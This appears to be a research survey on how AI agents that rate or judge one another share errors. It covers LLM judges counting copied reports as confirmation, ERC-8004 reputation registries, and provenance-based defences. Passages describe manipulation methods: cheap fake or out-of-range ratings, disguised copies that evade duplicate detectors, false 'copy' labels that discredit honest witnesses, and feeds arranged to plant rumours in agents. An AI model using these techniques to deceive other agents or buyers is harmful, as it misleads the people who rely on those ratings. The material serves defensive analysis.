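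All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Item difficulty, which Kohli measured by disagreement among the 100 people, accounted for at most 13.5 per cent of the gap between the actual vote and an independent one.

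Unanimity was still informative, because the models were correct about 68 per cent of the time on average but 91 per cent of the time when all nine gave the same answer. If the models had been independent, the expected figure for unanimous answers would have been 99.99 per cent.

By the same measure, Kohli found that human annotators were worth 5.8 independent votes on these items, compared with 2.2 for the models. The comparison is biased in the humans' favour because the answer key was the majority human view, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct.

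Voting has done better in other tests. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts judged labels for products sold online. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so the 21 votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed every individual judge. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, a vote among the three best models scored 0.900, the same as the best model alone, while votes among the best five and best seven scored 0.911. But the groups of five and seven contained only models already known to have done well on the test.

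Forecasts have produced the highest correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation would exist even if the models shared no faults, because sensible forecasters all miss in the same direction when an event surprises everyone. The human range also comes from earlier research, so the questions behind the two figures may not have been equally hard to predict.

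### Thirty-two reports from one document

These tests compare different models. Bara instead gave each document to many copies of the same small model, from Anthropic's Haiku class. Each document was a short memo about a fictional company's quarterly revenue. It gave one part of the revenue directly, another as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over an earlier figure. Each copy had to work out the total. Bara also made the figures in each memo somewhat wrong by a random amount, as figures in real documents often are.

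The companies were fictional so that the model could not have learned their revenue in training. As a check, Bara asked it to estimate each company's revenue from its name alone, and its guesses were far worse than always answering with the average.

For each of 300 companies, Bara combined between 1 and 32 reports into one revenue estimate, with a range meant to contain the true revenue 95 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the range contained the true revenue when the calculation treated the reports as independent.

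| Reports | Documents | Ranges that contained the true revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 94.0% |
| 16 | 1 | 40.0% |
| 32 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 16 | 16 | 92.7% |

When all the reports came from one document, each extra report narrowed the range but barely improved the estimate's accuracy. With 32 reports, the typical error was about five and a half times the calculated error. The problem disappeared when 16 reports came from 16 documents, and the calculation then did exactly as well as one that accounted for which report came from which document.

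Bara next adjusted the calculation to account for the shared document, but assumed that each agent misread it independently. With one document, the range now contained the true revenue much more often, between 85 and 94 per cent of the time depending on the number of reports. It fell short of 95 per cent because the agents often misread a document in the same way.

Bara used 100 other companies to measure how strongly the misreadings were related, and found a correlation of 0.719. This means about 72 per cent of the variance in reading errors was shared by all the agents that read the same memo, and the rest differed from agent to agent.

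Bara's estimates make it possible to divide the total variance of one report into three parts.

| Source of error | Share of variance | Does averaging reports on one memo reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The memo's own figures | 33% | No |
| Misreading common to all the agents | 48% | No |
| Misreading particular to one agent | 19% | Yes |

The agents' shared misreading did more harm than the error in the memo itself. By the formula for the effective number of reports, 32 reports on one memo were equivalent to about 1.2 independent reports. If the agents had misread the memo independently, the 32 reports would have been equivalent to about 2.9.

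When Bara included the common misreading in the calculation, the range contained the true revenue between 94.0 and 95.3 per cent of the time, however many reports there were. Bara decided to try this correction only after the simpler one had failed, so the result is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. But the figure of 0.719 came from separate companies, so Bara did not adjust it to fit the results.

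The 16 agents with separate documents all ran on the same model, but this did little harm. They seem to have made different mistakes on different memos, so their errors mostly cancelled out. A blind spot like the one about duplicate customers would not cancel out, because the agents would have it whichever database they inspected.

Bara tested only one model on one kind of arithmetic, and the model was not very reliable at it. A more capable model might make far fewer reading errors, in which case the document's own error would matter most. A designer therefore could not simply apply the figure of 0.719 to agents in general.

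### Do agents share errors when they rate one another?

No published study seems to measure how often AI agents make the same mistakes about other agents' conduct. A few studies come close by having models grade other models' answers.

Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. The judge gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. It also marked down more accurate models for correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A second judge with the same errors would have given the same incorrect marks.

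In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. The average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.61. Some of this agreement must have come from real differences in the quality of the answers, but Margalit and colleagues warn that judges may also agree because they share preferences, training data or systematic errors.

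They got a more encouraging result when they tested the judges on questions with known answers. The models' average scores from their peers tracked their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.90 on a test of common misconceptions and 0.87 on school mathematics. Peer ratings could therefore identify the better models, but a ranking can be correct even if the judges share errors. If every judge overlooks the same fault in all 12 models, the order stays the same and all the scores are too high. Those scores would mislead a buyer who needs to know whether a contractor is good enough, not just better than its rivals.

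Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, came closer to rating agents in real use. They had a Gemma model rate comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and a Claude model rate 3,306 of them again. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.85. Google makes Gemma and Anthropic makes Claude, so this is some evidence that the ratings did not depend on one developer's model. But the two models could also agree because both were wrong about the same agents.

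Researchers who have found correlated errors in grading have had trouble explaining them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models and specialised decision models made many of the same errors when they applied a written marking scheme. The possible causes, which the data could not separate, included shared training, overly literal reading, a reluctance to award top marks, and disagreement among the human markers who had set the standard. The cause matters because a reluctance to award top marks would affect agents' reputations very differently from a tendency to overlook bad work.

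Shared judgments can also harm the agent under review. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each chose a language model at random to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview from any firm. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, so not all of the difference is error. But buyers who never spoke to each other could turn away a good contractor in the same way because its work looks odd to one model.

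None of these results gives a figure that a marketplace could use for its own witnesses. Witnesses usually see different jobs, so their errors should be less correlated than those of models answering the same question. But they may also share a habit, such as trusting contractors who say they have finished the work, which would make their errors more correlated. To measure the correlation, researchers could plant known faults in contractors' work and have agents built on the same and different base models inspect separate jobs. They could then compare how often two witnesses praise the same bad contractor with the rate expected if their errors were independent.

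## Do today's agent systems count repeated testimony as confirmation?

A buying agent with ten ratings of a contractor can have its language model judge the text, or it can combine the scores with a formula. Both methods can count the same testimony several times. Researchers have tested how models respond to copied reports, and anyone can check whether a published formula accounts for copies.

### Models that read several copies of a report

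After measuring how much news is copied, Metales and colleagues tested whether language models count the copies as confirmation. They invented people and wrote true and false claims about them, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". Four models served as judges. Each saw a claim with short reports from invented outlets and had to answer "True" or "False". The models could not have learned about these people in training, so they had little evidence except the reports. Without a report, no judge accepted more than 1 per cent of the 80 false claims.

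The table shows the share of those claims that each judge accepted. The label was a note under the reports saying that they were all reprints of one wire story and therefore one source.

| What the judge saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three identical copies from three outlets | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
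| Three identical copies from one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Three differently worded reports | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three copies labelled as one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

Acceptance by phi4, a small model from Microsoft, rose from 0.21 with one report to 0.90 with three copies. Labeling the copies as coming from one source reduced acceptance only to 0.82, a difference that could be due to chance.

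Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, accepted 64 per cent of the claims with one report and 76 per cent with three copies of it, a difference that could also be chance. When the reports were labelled as copies, it accepted none of the claims. That is safer than phi4's response but still incorrect. Three copies should count the same as one report, so it should have accepted about 64 per cent. It also rejected all the true claims that carried the label, so it seems to have treated the label as a warning that the story was false. Someone could exploit this to discredit a contractor's honest witnesses by falsely labelling their ratings as copies. Falsely labelling three copies as independent did not significantly raise any judge's acceptance rate.

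When the judge could also answer "Unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11 per cent of the claims after one report and 59 per cent after three copies, and was unsure about the rest. So it does count copies to some extent, which the forced choice between true and false had partly hidden. With the label, it answered "Unsure" every time, which is reasonable for a single unconfirmed report. This version of the test is probably closer to a real buyer's situation, because a buyer can usually wait or ask for more evidence.

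Three differently worded versions of a story fully convinced Gemini 2.5 Pro, although one source can easily write all three. When the researchers labelled the versions as rewrites of one story, Gemini's acceptance fell from 1.00 to 0.36, but phi4's stayed at 0.99. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, mostly reacted to the outlets' names. It accepted none of the claims when the copies carried one name and 71 per cent when they carried three, so a dishonest contractor would give its copies different names.

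More copies of a report did not always increase acceptance. With ten copies, acceptance fell to 0.44 for Llama 3.2 and 0.50 for phi4. Part of phi4's drop came from answers that were cut off before reaching a verdict, and excluding them raises its figure to 0.61. Acceptance did not fall for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93 per cent of the claims after a single report, so copies could raise its acceptance very little.

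These mistakes last longer if a system stores the claims its judge accepts. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news about 671 claims, a quarter of them false. Each false claim had one original report and ten copies, while each true claim had one to three independent sources. A rule that accepted any claim after three reports let in every false claim and only a quarter of the true ones. The language models did better than that rule, but false claims still made up 41 per cent of what Llama 3.2 accepted and 28 per cent of what phi4 accepted. Accepting every claim would have kept that share to a quarter. The two Gemini models, at 23 and 24 per cent, did only slightly better than that.

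All four judges are old models. The newest one Metales and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google has since released others, including the Gemini 3.1 Pro that took the Colombian law test. No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The difference between phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gives some reason to expect that newer models will respond to labels, but not that they will give copies the right weight.

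### One feed, five readers

Agents that never copy one another can still agree because they read the same feed, as in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. For each of the experiment's 1,090 rumours about six news events, a program selected true social media posts and arranged them to suggest the rumour without stating it. Five agents running on the same model each read the posts and wrote down their conclusions before learning which rumour they had to assess.

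In one example, posts about the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the beginning and later reported his death. All five agents concluded that he was the first victim, though none of the posts said so. Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted more than 65 per cent of the rumours overall, and neither a vote among the five agents nor a judge brought acceptance below 50 per cent.

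The vote could do little, because all five agents read the same posts and used the same model. The judge sometimes helped, as when it rejected a rumour about the gunman in a shooting in Ottawa that four of the five agents had accepted. But it could misread the posts in the same way the agents did, and it also had five reports supporting the wrong answer.

The experiment did not include agents that read separate feeds, so it cannot show how much of the agreement came from a shared feed. The acceptance rates measure belief in claims that the posts did not establish, some of which may have been true.

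### How claimed origins and track records affect a model

A model that discounts copies has to rely on what it is told about where they came from. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, examined how such information changes a model's answers. In more than ten million trials with twelve models, they recorded the probability a model assigned to each possible answer, then showed it an answer from an outside source. For example, a calculator might give 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the right answer is 127.

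The source named in the prompt affected how much a model changed its opinion, even after the researchers allowed for how plausible the model had already found the answer. In the arithmetic tests, models kept more of their earlier opinion when a user proposed a number than when a tool reported the same number. Whoever writes a message can usually choose which source it names. A rating labeled as the result of an automatic test may therefore carry more weight than a customer's rating, even if no one ran the test.

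Kawada and Kellis also compared the models with Bayes' rule. The models behaved as if they had raised their starting odds to a power between 0.20 and 0.65 before applying the rule. With a power of 0.5, for instance, a model that started at 9 to 1 against an answer would behave as if it had started at 3 to 1 against. Outside claims therefore moved the models more easily than they should have.

A wrong answer was more persuasive if the model was already inclined to give it. If a buyer shares a base model with its witnesses, the flaw that leads them to give a false rating is therefore likely to make the buyer more willing to believe it. Kawada and Kellis tested problems with known answers rather than ratings, and nobody has yet measured how strong this effect is when agents judge one another.

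Models sometimes used answers they had recognised as wrong. In logic puzzles, they adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. Similarly, a model might know that two ratings share a source and still count both. That would fit phi4's behaviour, though other explanations are possible.

In *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), an agent acted on a publisher's false claim about a rival product even when told that the publisher had made it. The agent had to choose between two software packages, and the publisher of one had falsely written in its description that the other was no longer under development. The agent chose the package with the false claim in all 72 cases, and did so again in all 72 when the researchers labelled every description as a statement by its publisher. It repeated the label in its explanation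 but still reasoned from the claim. The strongest form of labelling cut the false claim's success rate to 4.2 per cent, but disturbed honest choices more than removing the offending sentences did. Among 13 other agents, the false claim succeeded in about half of all decisions, with rates for individual models ranging from zero to almost 100 per cent.

A buyer could instead check how often each witness had been right before. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models the answers of two other agents and a record of five earlier rounds in which one agent had always been right and the other always wrong. They then swapped the agents' behaviour without telling the model, so a model that relied on the record should have followed the wrong agent and scored badly. One version of Alibaba's Qwen model, trained on this task, fell only from 73 to 62 per cent on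 a mathematics test after the swap, so it was mostly ignoring the record.

When both agents were wrong, the model's accuracy fell to 5 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the same model trained to work alone. It had abandoned many answers it could probably have found without help.

Zhou and colleagues got better results by making the model assess the track record before it saw the new answers. In a programming test, this raised an untrained Qwen model's score from 50 to 76 per cent. A track record shows how often a witness is right, but two witnesses with excellent records can still make the same mistakes.

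### What ERC-8004 records about an agent

ERC-8004 is a public standard for identifying and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and has three parts. The *Identity Registry* gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The *Reputation Registry* stores ratings from other parties. The *Validation Registry* is meant to store the results of independent checks, such as repeating the agent's work or verifying a cryptographic proof that it ran the right program.

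Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They found no Validation Registry operating on any of the three, so buyers had only the ratings. About 173,000 agents had registered, but at most 15 per cent on any chain had a valid file that listed a service. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, put the number of agent identities in blockchain markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026.

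| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

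The registry's built-in summary averages the ratings that the buyer selects. Every rating counts equally, including repeated ratings from one reviewer. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. This isn't necessarily fraud, since a monitoring service might check an agent every hour. But if those 1,181 ratings were all 100 and ten other reviewers each gave the agent 0, the average would be 99, whereas counting each reviewer once would make it 9.

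Reviewers also don't have to keep to a scale of 0 to 100. The standard allows almost any number, partly so that people can record things like revenue or response times. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target of t, an attacker needs only one rating of

(n + 1)t − nm

An agent with nine ratings averaging 60 would reach an average of 90 after a single rating of 360. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Limiting each rating to 100 would prevent this, but most agents had so few ratings that the typical agent needed only one more perfect rating to pass 90.

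Fabricating a reputation is therefore cheap. The typical attack on Base costs the fee for one rating, about a quarter of a cent, while the typical agent there had received $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace. An attacker would gain little from most of these agents today, but the fee would not rise if the agents began to handle more money.

Almost no ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. Reviewers can attach proof of payment or a link to a task, but the registry neither requires nor checks this evidence. Because reviewers could have used an agent without attaching proof, Xiong and colleagues also looked at payment histories on Base. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers there had ever made the type of transfer that agents commonly use to pay one another. Some of the rest may have used free services or paid in other ways, but it is unlikely that most of them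 were customers.

The standard's designers anticipated part of this problem. They warn in the specification that anyone can distort an unfiltered average with reviews from many false identities, and the summary function requires the buyer to list the reviewers to include. They expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, but according to Xiong and colleagues, those services do not yet exist on the scale the standard needs. For now, a buyer that has never dealt with any of the reviewers has little basis for choosing among them.

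### A formula that adds up witnesses

Research designs for agent reputation use more careful methods than a plain average. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAPS, a system in which each agent has a "watchdog" that checks the messages it receives. For every other agent, the watchdog keeps one count of good messages and one of bad. Both counts start at 1, and older observations gradually lose weight. The agent can also ask witnesses for their counts, multiply them by a discount between 0 and 1, and add the result to its own.

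Suppose the discount is 0.2 and the buyer has no experience of the contractor, so its counts start at 1 good and 1 bad. If one witness reports 9 good and 1 bad, the buyer adds 1.8 and 0.2, for totals of 2.8 and 1.2, and estimates the chance of good work at 2.8/4, or 0.70. If ten witnesses report the same counts, the buyer adds 18 and 2, for totals of 19 and 3, and its estimate rises to 19/22, or 0.86.

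The estimate is 0.86 whether the ten witnesses observed different jobs or all repeated one witness's opinion. In the second case, it should have stayed at 0.70. The discount limits how much each witness can add, but the merging formula has no term for dependence between witnesses, so enough witnesses can offset the discount.

RAPS does test a witness's credibility. It divides the gap between the witness's estimate and the buyer's by their combined uncertainty, and treats the witness as suspect if the result reaches a set limit. This protects the buyer from wild accusations, but it also favours whichever opinion arrives first. Suppose the limit is 2 and a truthful witness has counts of 1 good and 9 bad. Before the buyer has heard from anyone, this witness scores about 1.3 and passes. After the ten favourable reports, all copies of one mistake, it scores about 6.6 and fails. Unless the buyer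 already trusts the witness, its evidence no longer counts, and the failure lowers its credibility in later rounds.

The buyer could use the effective number of reports to correct for correlated errors, multiplying the weight of each of m witnesses by 1 / (1 + r(m − 1)), where r is the correlation between their errors. With r = 0.6, the ten witnesses would count as about 1.6 independent witnesses, and the estimate would be 0.74 instead of 0.86. The correction is approximate, and someone would first have to measure r.

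In their own tests of RAPS, Li and colleagues had three of the five agents deliberately give misleading answers on a general knowledge test. The system scored 83 per cent with its reputation component and 33 per cent without it. The agents and their watchdogs ran on the same base model, but the watchdogs could still catch the saboteurs because their instructions differed. If an agent makes an honest mistake that comes from the base model, however, its watchdog may share the mistake and record the message as good. With five honest agents, the reputation component improved the score by only 1.3 points, though there was also less misbehaviour for it to find.

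### One owner with many agents, or many owners with one model

Ten favourable ratings of a bad contractor can come from a Sybil attack, in which one owner coordinates ratings from ten identities. They can also come, without any coordination, from ten honest owners whose agents share a base model and its blind spot.

Most proposed defences deal with the Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as possibly coordinated if the same account had paid for their first transactions, and they recommend limiting the influence of each such group. Shared funding does not prove that the reviewers have the same owner, because a platform may pay the first fees for unrelated customers. But the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores with the same wording, one after another, which looks more like automation than separate opinions.

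AgentValve goes further and limits how much money false identities can put at risk. Each agent states how much money it trusts others with, and a payment goes through only if a chain of such trust connects the buyer to the seller. If honest agents trust a fraudster and its associates with $20 in total, at most $20 of the honest agents' money can be at risk at one time, however many identities the fraudster creates. The limit held in simulations with up to 10,000 false identities.

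Neither defence would detect the ten honest agents, because they have separate owners and funds, and each has paid for a real job and left one rating. Zhang and colleagues assume that an honest buyer's feedback reflects the service it received, but an honest buyer with a blind spot would leave positive feedback for bad work. AgentValve would then release the trust it had set aside for that payment, making it available for the next payment to the same contractor.

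Limits per owner can remove useful evidence. One company might run two agents on different base models and have them inspect different jobs. Their errors could be less correlated than those of two agents with unrelated owners that share a base model, although the company's interests might influence both of its agents.

To limit the influence of each base model, a buyer would need to know which model each reviewer used. An ERC-8004 feedback file must identify the rated agent, the reviewer, the time and the score, and it can include the tool, the task and proof of payment. The fields Xiong and colleagues list do not include the reviewer's base model or the ratings the reviewer read before writing its own.

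## Can records of where testimony came from protect agent reputation?

A *provenance record* lists the sources, tools, models and earlier reports used to produce a report. A buyer could use these records to tell whether ten reviewers had read the same log or run on the same base model. Some professions already record parts of this information: intelligence analysts write source descriptors, newspapers credit other outlets, and medical researchers register trials.

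### What a rating's record would contain

| Field | What the witness would record | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The job it paid for or inspected, or the fact that it saw none | Newsroom rules on first-hand knowledge |
| Evidence | Each log, test result or document it read, with the version | Endnotes that cite the most original source |
| Earlier ratings | Every rating of the contractor it saw before writing its own | Credits to the outlet that first reported a story |
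| Tools | The tests, search services and databases it used | Citations of AI services in intelligence assessments |
| Base model | The model and its version | Source descriptors |

Each job log and each rating would also need a permanent number, like a clinical trial's registration number. Otherwise two witnesses could cite the same log under different names, and a buyer would count it as two.

The first field separates witnesses who saw the work from witnesses who heard about it. *Stored Is Not Supported*, the paper on agents with long-term memory, similarly distinguishes observed events from attributed reports. In its system, an authenticated message can be evidence that its sender said something, but it never counts as a direct observation. The system may keep a model's own guess as a hypothesis, but may not promote it to an observation. An agent that had only read another agent's praise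 would therefore have to record it as the other agent's statement.

*SCAFFOLD* (Cho and Gupta, 2026) proposes a similar record for tests of reusable agent procedures, which also includes each test's conditions, date and known limitations. In one example, a company has tested a refund procedure on amounts up to $100. Those tests do not justify using it for a $150 refund in a region with different approval rules. Likewise, an agent's rating from a job with a thousand customer records may be a poor guide to its performance on a job with ten million. The proposal is conceptual, and Cho and Gupta ran no experiments.

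### Counting roots instead of ratings

A marketplace that had these records could apply the independence test from *Stored Is Not Supported*, which requires two ratings to have accepted source roots but none in common. If R₁ and R₂ are their sets of accepted roots, the test is

R₁ ≠ ∅, R₂ ≠ ∅ and R₁ ∩ R₂ = ∅

Suppose the contractor has five favourable ratings.

| Rating | How the witness reached it | Source root |
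|---|---|---|
| A | Read the transaction log of job 1 | Log 1 |
| B | Read rating A and reworded it | Log 1 |
| C | Read a summary of the log of job 1 | Log 1 |
| D | Inspected job 2 | Log 2 |
| E | Inspected job 3 | Log 3 |

The five ratings form ten pairs. The rule rejects A–B, A–C and B–C, and accepts the other seven. Most of the accepted pairs reuse log 1, so they do not amount to seven sources. At most three ratings, such as A, D and E, can be chosen without any two sharing a root. If each witness is right 70 per cent of the time, three independent favourable ratings give a probability of 0.927 that the contractor is reliable. Counting all five as independent would give 0.986.

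Each rating must have a root because a witness might otherwise gain by declaring nothing. The rule doesn't treat a rating with an empty record as independent of any other rating, even though they share no root.

The rule can be too strict. C read a summary of the log and may have noticed something A missed, but C gets no credit under the rule. If errors in readings of the log correlate at 0.6, the three ratings based on it are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ratings, but the rule counts them as one. The rule also discards evidence when roots partly overlap. A sixth witness that read log 1 and inspected a new job 4 would share a root with A, so the largest independent group would still have three members despite the new evidence from job 4.

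In a test with 24 handwritten cases, a system using the rule and several other checks blocked all 19 unsupported or outdated statements and kept all five valid ones. A system that checked only source labels let through 18 of the 19. Three cases involved disguised duplicates, including a claim three steps from its root. But the researchers supplied each case's list of roots, and no language model took part. The test therefore shows that the rule works on correct records, but not that agents can produce them.

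Now suppose all five witnesses run on the same base model, which overlooks duplicate customers. Under the rule, there are still three independent sources, because logs 1, 2 and 3 are different logs. If this flaw makes the witnesses wrong about exactly the same contractors, the ratings from witnesses A, D and E together provide only as much evidence as one rating, and the probability should be 0.70 instead of 0.927.

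The marketplace could close this gap by treating the base model as a root, but all five ratings would then share a root and count as one. Counting them as one is too strict if the model makes different mistakes on different jobs. In Bara's experiment, 16 agents ran on one model but read separate documents, and treating them as independent did little harm.

A better use of the base-model field is to reduce the weight of witnesses that share a model. By the formula for the effective number of reports, the three sources would count as 2.5 reports if their errors correlated at 0.1, and as 1.4 if they correlated at 0.6. Someone would have to measure the correlation for that model on that kind of job to choose between these figures.

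### Why wording cannot replace the record

Since many witnesses will not keep records, a marketplace might try to infer common sources from the text of the ratings. Bara tested one such method. Each of 200 fictional companies had four reports estimating its revenue, based either on one shared memo or on four separate memos. A program then replaced the reports' written explanations with stock text that made the four look either alike or different, and left the estimates unchanged.

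A second program grouped explanations with similar meanings and took the number of groups as the number of sources. Changing the style raised this number by 1.425 on average. Increasing the true number of memos from one to four raised it by only 0.040, a difference that could be due to chance. The program merged 62 per cent of the pairs from different memos when the explanations looked alike, and separated 85 per cent of the pairs from the same memo when they looked different. Bara tried every similarity threshold, and at each one at least one of these error rates was about 85 per cent or higher.

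Bara designed the two styles to fool the program, so ordinary ratings might mislead it less often. But a contractor who wanted copies to look independent could also design styles to fool it.

In the study of copied news, Metales and colleagues' text-matching program missed every machine rewrite, but their second test, which compares names, dates, numbers and quotations, caught most of them. It treats the later of two articles as a copy if fewer than 40 per cent of these items are new. It caught 91 per cent of the rewrites by phi4, 90 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 81 per cent of those by Llama 3.2, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When the researchers told phi4 to invent a few extra details, the test caught 74 per cent. It detected few of the articles that journalists had derived from a common source, probably because journalists usually add names and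 figures of their own.

The researchers then used both tests to filter what a model reads before it judges a claim. The filter links copies into chains and shows the model only the earliest report in each chain. The researchers inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles and measured how many of those claims the models accepted.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
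|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, copied word for word | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, reworded | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two colluding outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The filter helped even phi4, which had ignored labels saying that reports were copies. Removing the copies worked better than asking the model to discount them. The first row somewhat overstates how well the filter works, because the text-matching program had itself picked out the copied articles used in that test. The test with rewritten articles did not have this problem.

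Llama 3.2 also accepted fewer true claims, because repetition had been making it more likely to accept those too. The filter did not protect against collusion, because two outlets can agree to tell the same lie without copying each other.

A missed copy can undo much of the benefit, because the model then receives what appear to be two sources. In 20 groups of ten rewrites, the names-and-numbers test missed 6 per cent of the copies. These misses were concentrated in a few groups. Only 15 per cent of the groups had at least one, compared with the 46 per cent expected if the misses had been unrelated. An attacker who found an easily disguised article could therefore get many copies of it past the test.

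The test would probably work less well on ratings. A rating may be only a sentence long, and two honest customers of the same contractor will often mention the same service and the same price. Similarity is still a reason to examine the records. If two ratings cite separate jobs but misspell the same name in the same way, someone should check whether both jobs took place.

### Recalculating scores after a source is withdrawn

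Suppose an investigator discovers that somebody forged log 1. Ratings A, B and C should lose their support, and with only D and E left, the probability that the contractor is reliable should fall from 0.927 to 0.845. If the marketplace removed only the ratings that named the log, B might stay, because it cited only rating A. A buyer who treated B, D and E as independent would still calculate 0.927. Fabrication notices and journal retractions often fail in this way.

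However, a withdrawal should not remove everything connected to the source. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) points out that some items reachable from the withdrawn one may not need revision, because they have other support. Under the rule in *Stored Is Not Supported*, a claim survives if at least one complete set of evidence for it remains. If B had also inspected its own job, and that job was enough to justify the rating, B would stay.

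Checking whether the remaining evidence is enough can be difficult. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a repair method that keeps an item if at least one of its sources is unaffected. The paper acknowledges that the method would keep a travel plan with a destination and a budget even if the remaining source supported only the destination. Similarly, a rating that called the contractor fast and accurate could remain even if the only evidence left was about speed.

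*Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) tested withdrawal on a larger scale. A language model read 300 cancer research abstracts, 61 of them from retracted papers, and built a network of 24,381 facts, links and summaries. Initially, 32.2 per cent of test searches returned something that had lost its support. Deleting the facts taken directly from the retracted papers reduced this only to 28.0 per cent, because links and summaries built on those facts remained.

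The alternative, rebuilding the network without the retracted papers and comparing the two versions, is unreliable because a language model's output varies between runs. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248. A marketplace that asked its witnesses to redo their ratings would similarly be unable to tell which changes came from the forged log.

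Choudhary instead had the model write a *receipt* for each item when creating it. A receipt lists alternative sets of evidence, each of which the model labels as sufficient by itself. When a source is withdrawn, a program deletes every item whose sets all contain that source. Deletion took 1 to 21 milliseconds for the whole network and did not require running the model again.

The receipts were sometimes wrong. Choudhary checked them by removing the withdrawn evidence and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion.

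| What the receipt covered | Agreement after retracting papers | Agreement after withdrawing a type of relation |
|---|---|---|
| A decision that two names meant the same thing | 68% | 85% |
| A whole summary, with one list of evidence | 33% | 36% |
| A single sentence of a summary | 100% | 88% |

Errors in the summary receipts nearly always left in content that should have been removed, because evidence for one sentence could keep the entire summary in place. Some of these figures come from small samples, and the retraction test covered only seven summaries. When the system relied on all receipts except those for whole summaries, fewer than 1 per cent of searches returned content that had lost its support.

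A marketplace should therefore break a rating into narrow claims. "Finished on time" and "left no duplicate customers" should each have their own evidence, so that a forged timestamp would invalidate only the first. For the witness that inspected job 4, the marketplace could also count the claims about that job separately from those based on log 1.

The marketplace would have to store the links between sources, ratings and scores, and be able to follow them from a source to everything based on it. Even small gaps in these records matter, because one missing link near the source can hide everything further down the chain. In *MEMOREPAIR* (2026), which describes a repair system for agents' memories, deleting 1 per cent of the links produced a leakage rate of 17.7 per cent, meaning that material affected by a withdrawal stayed in use.

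A list of what a witness read only approximates what it relied on. *MemShift* (2026) notes the same problem when people withdraw consent to the use of their data. An agent may open twenty documents and use two. If the record lists all twenty, the marketplace will re-examine ratings unnecessarily, but if the agent chooses which to list, it may leave out one that mattered. It is probably safer to store both the full list and the agent's selection.

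Witnesses would need to record the version of their base model as well as its name. Then, if a developer found that one version overlooked duplicate customers, the marketplace could find the ratings written with that version and reduce their weight or ask for new inspections.

ERC-8004 has some of these features. Xiong and colleagues explain that reviewers can revoke their own ratings, and that the registry flags a revoked rating without deleting it, so later readers can see both the rating and its revocation. Anyone else who finds a rating false can only attach a response. The registry permanently stores the score, two descriptive tags and the revocation flag, but the fuller feedback file is stored elsewhere, sometimes on an ordinary web server. Any record of sources in that file is lost if the file disappears.

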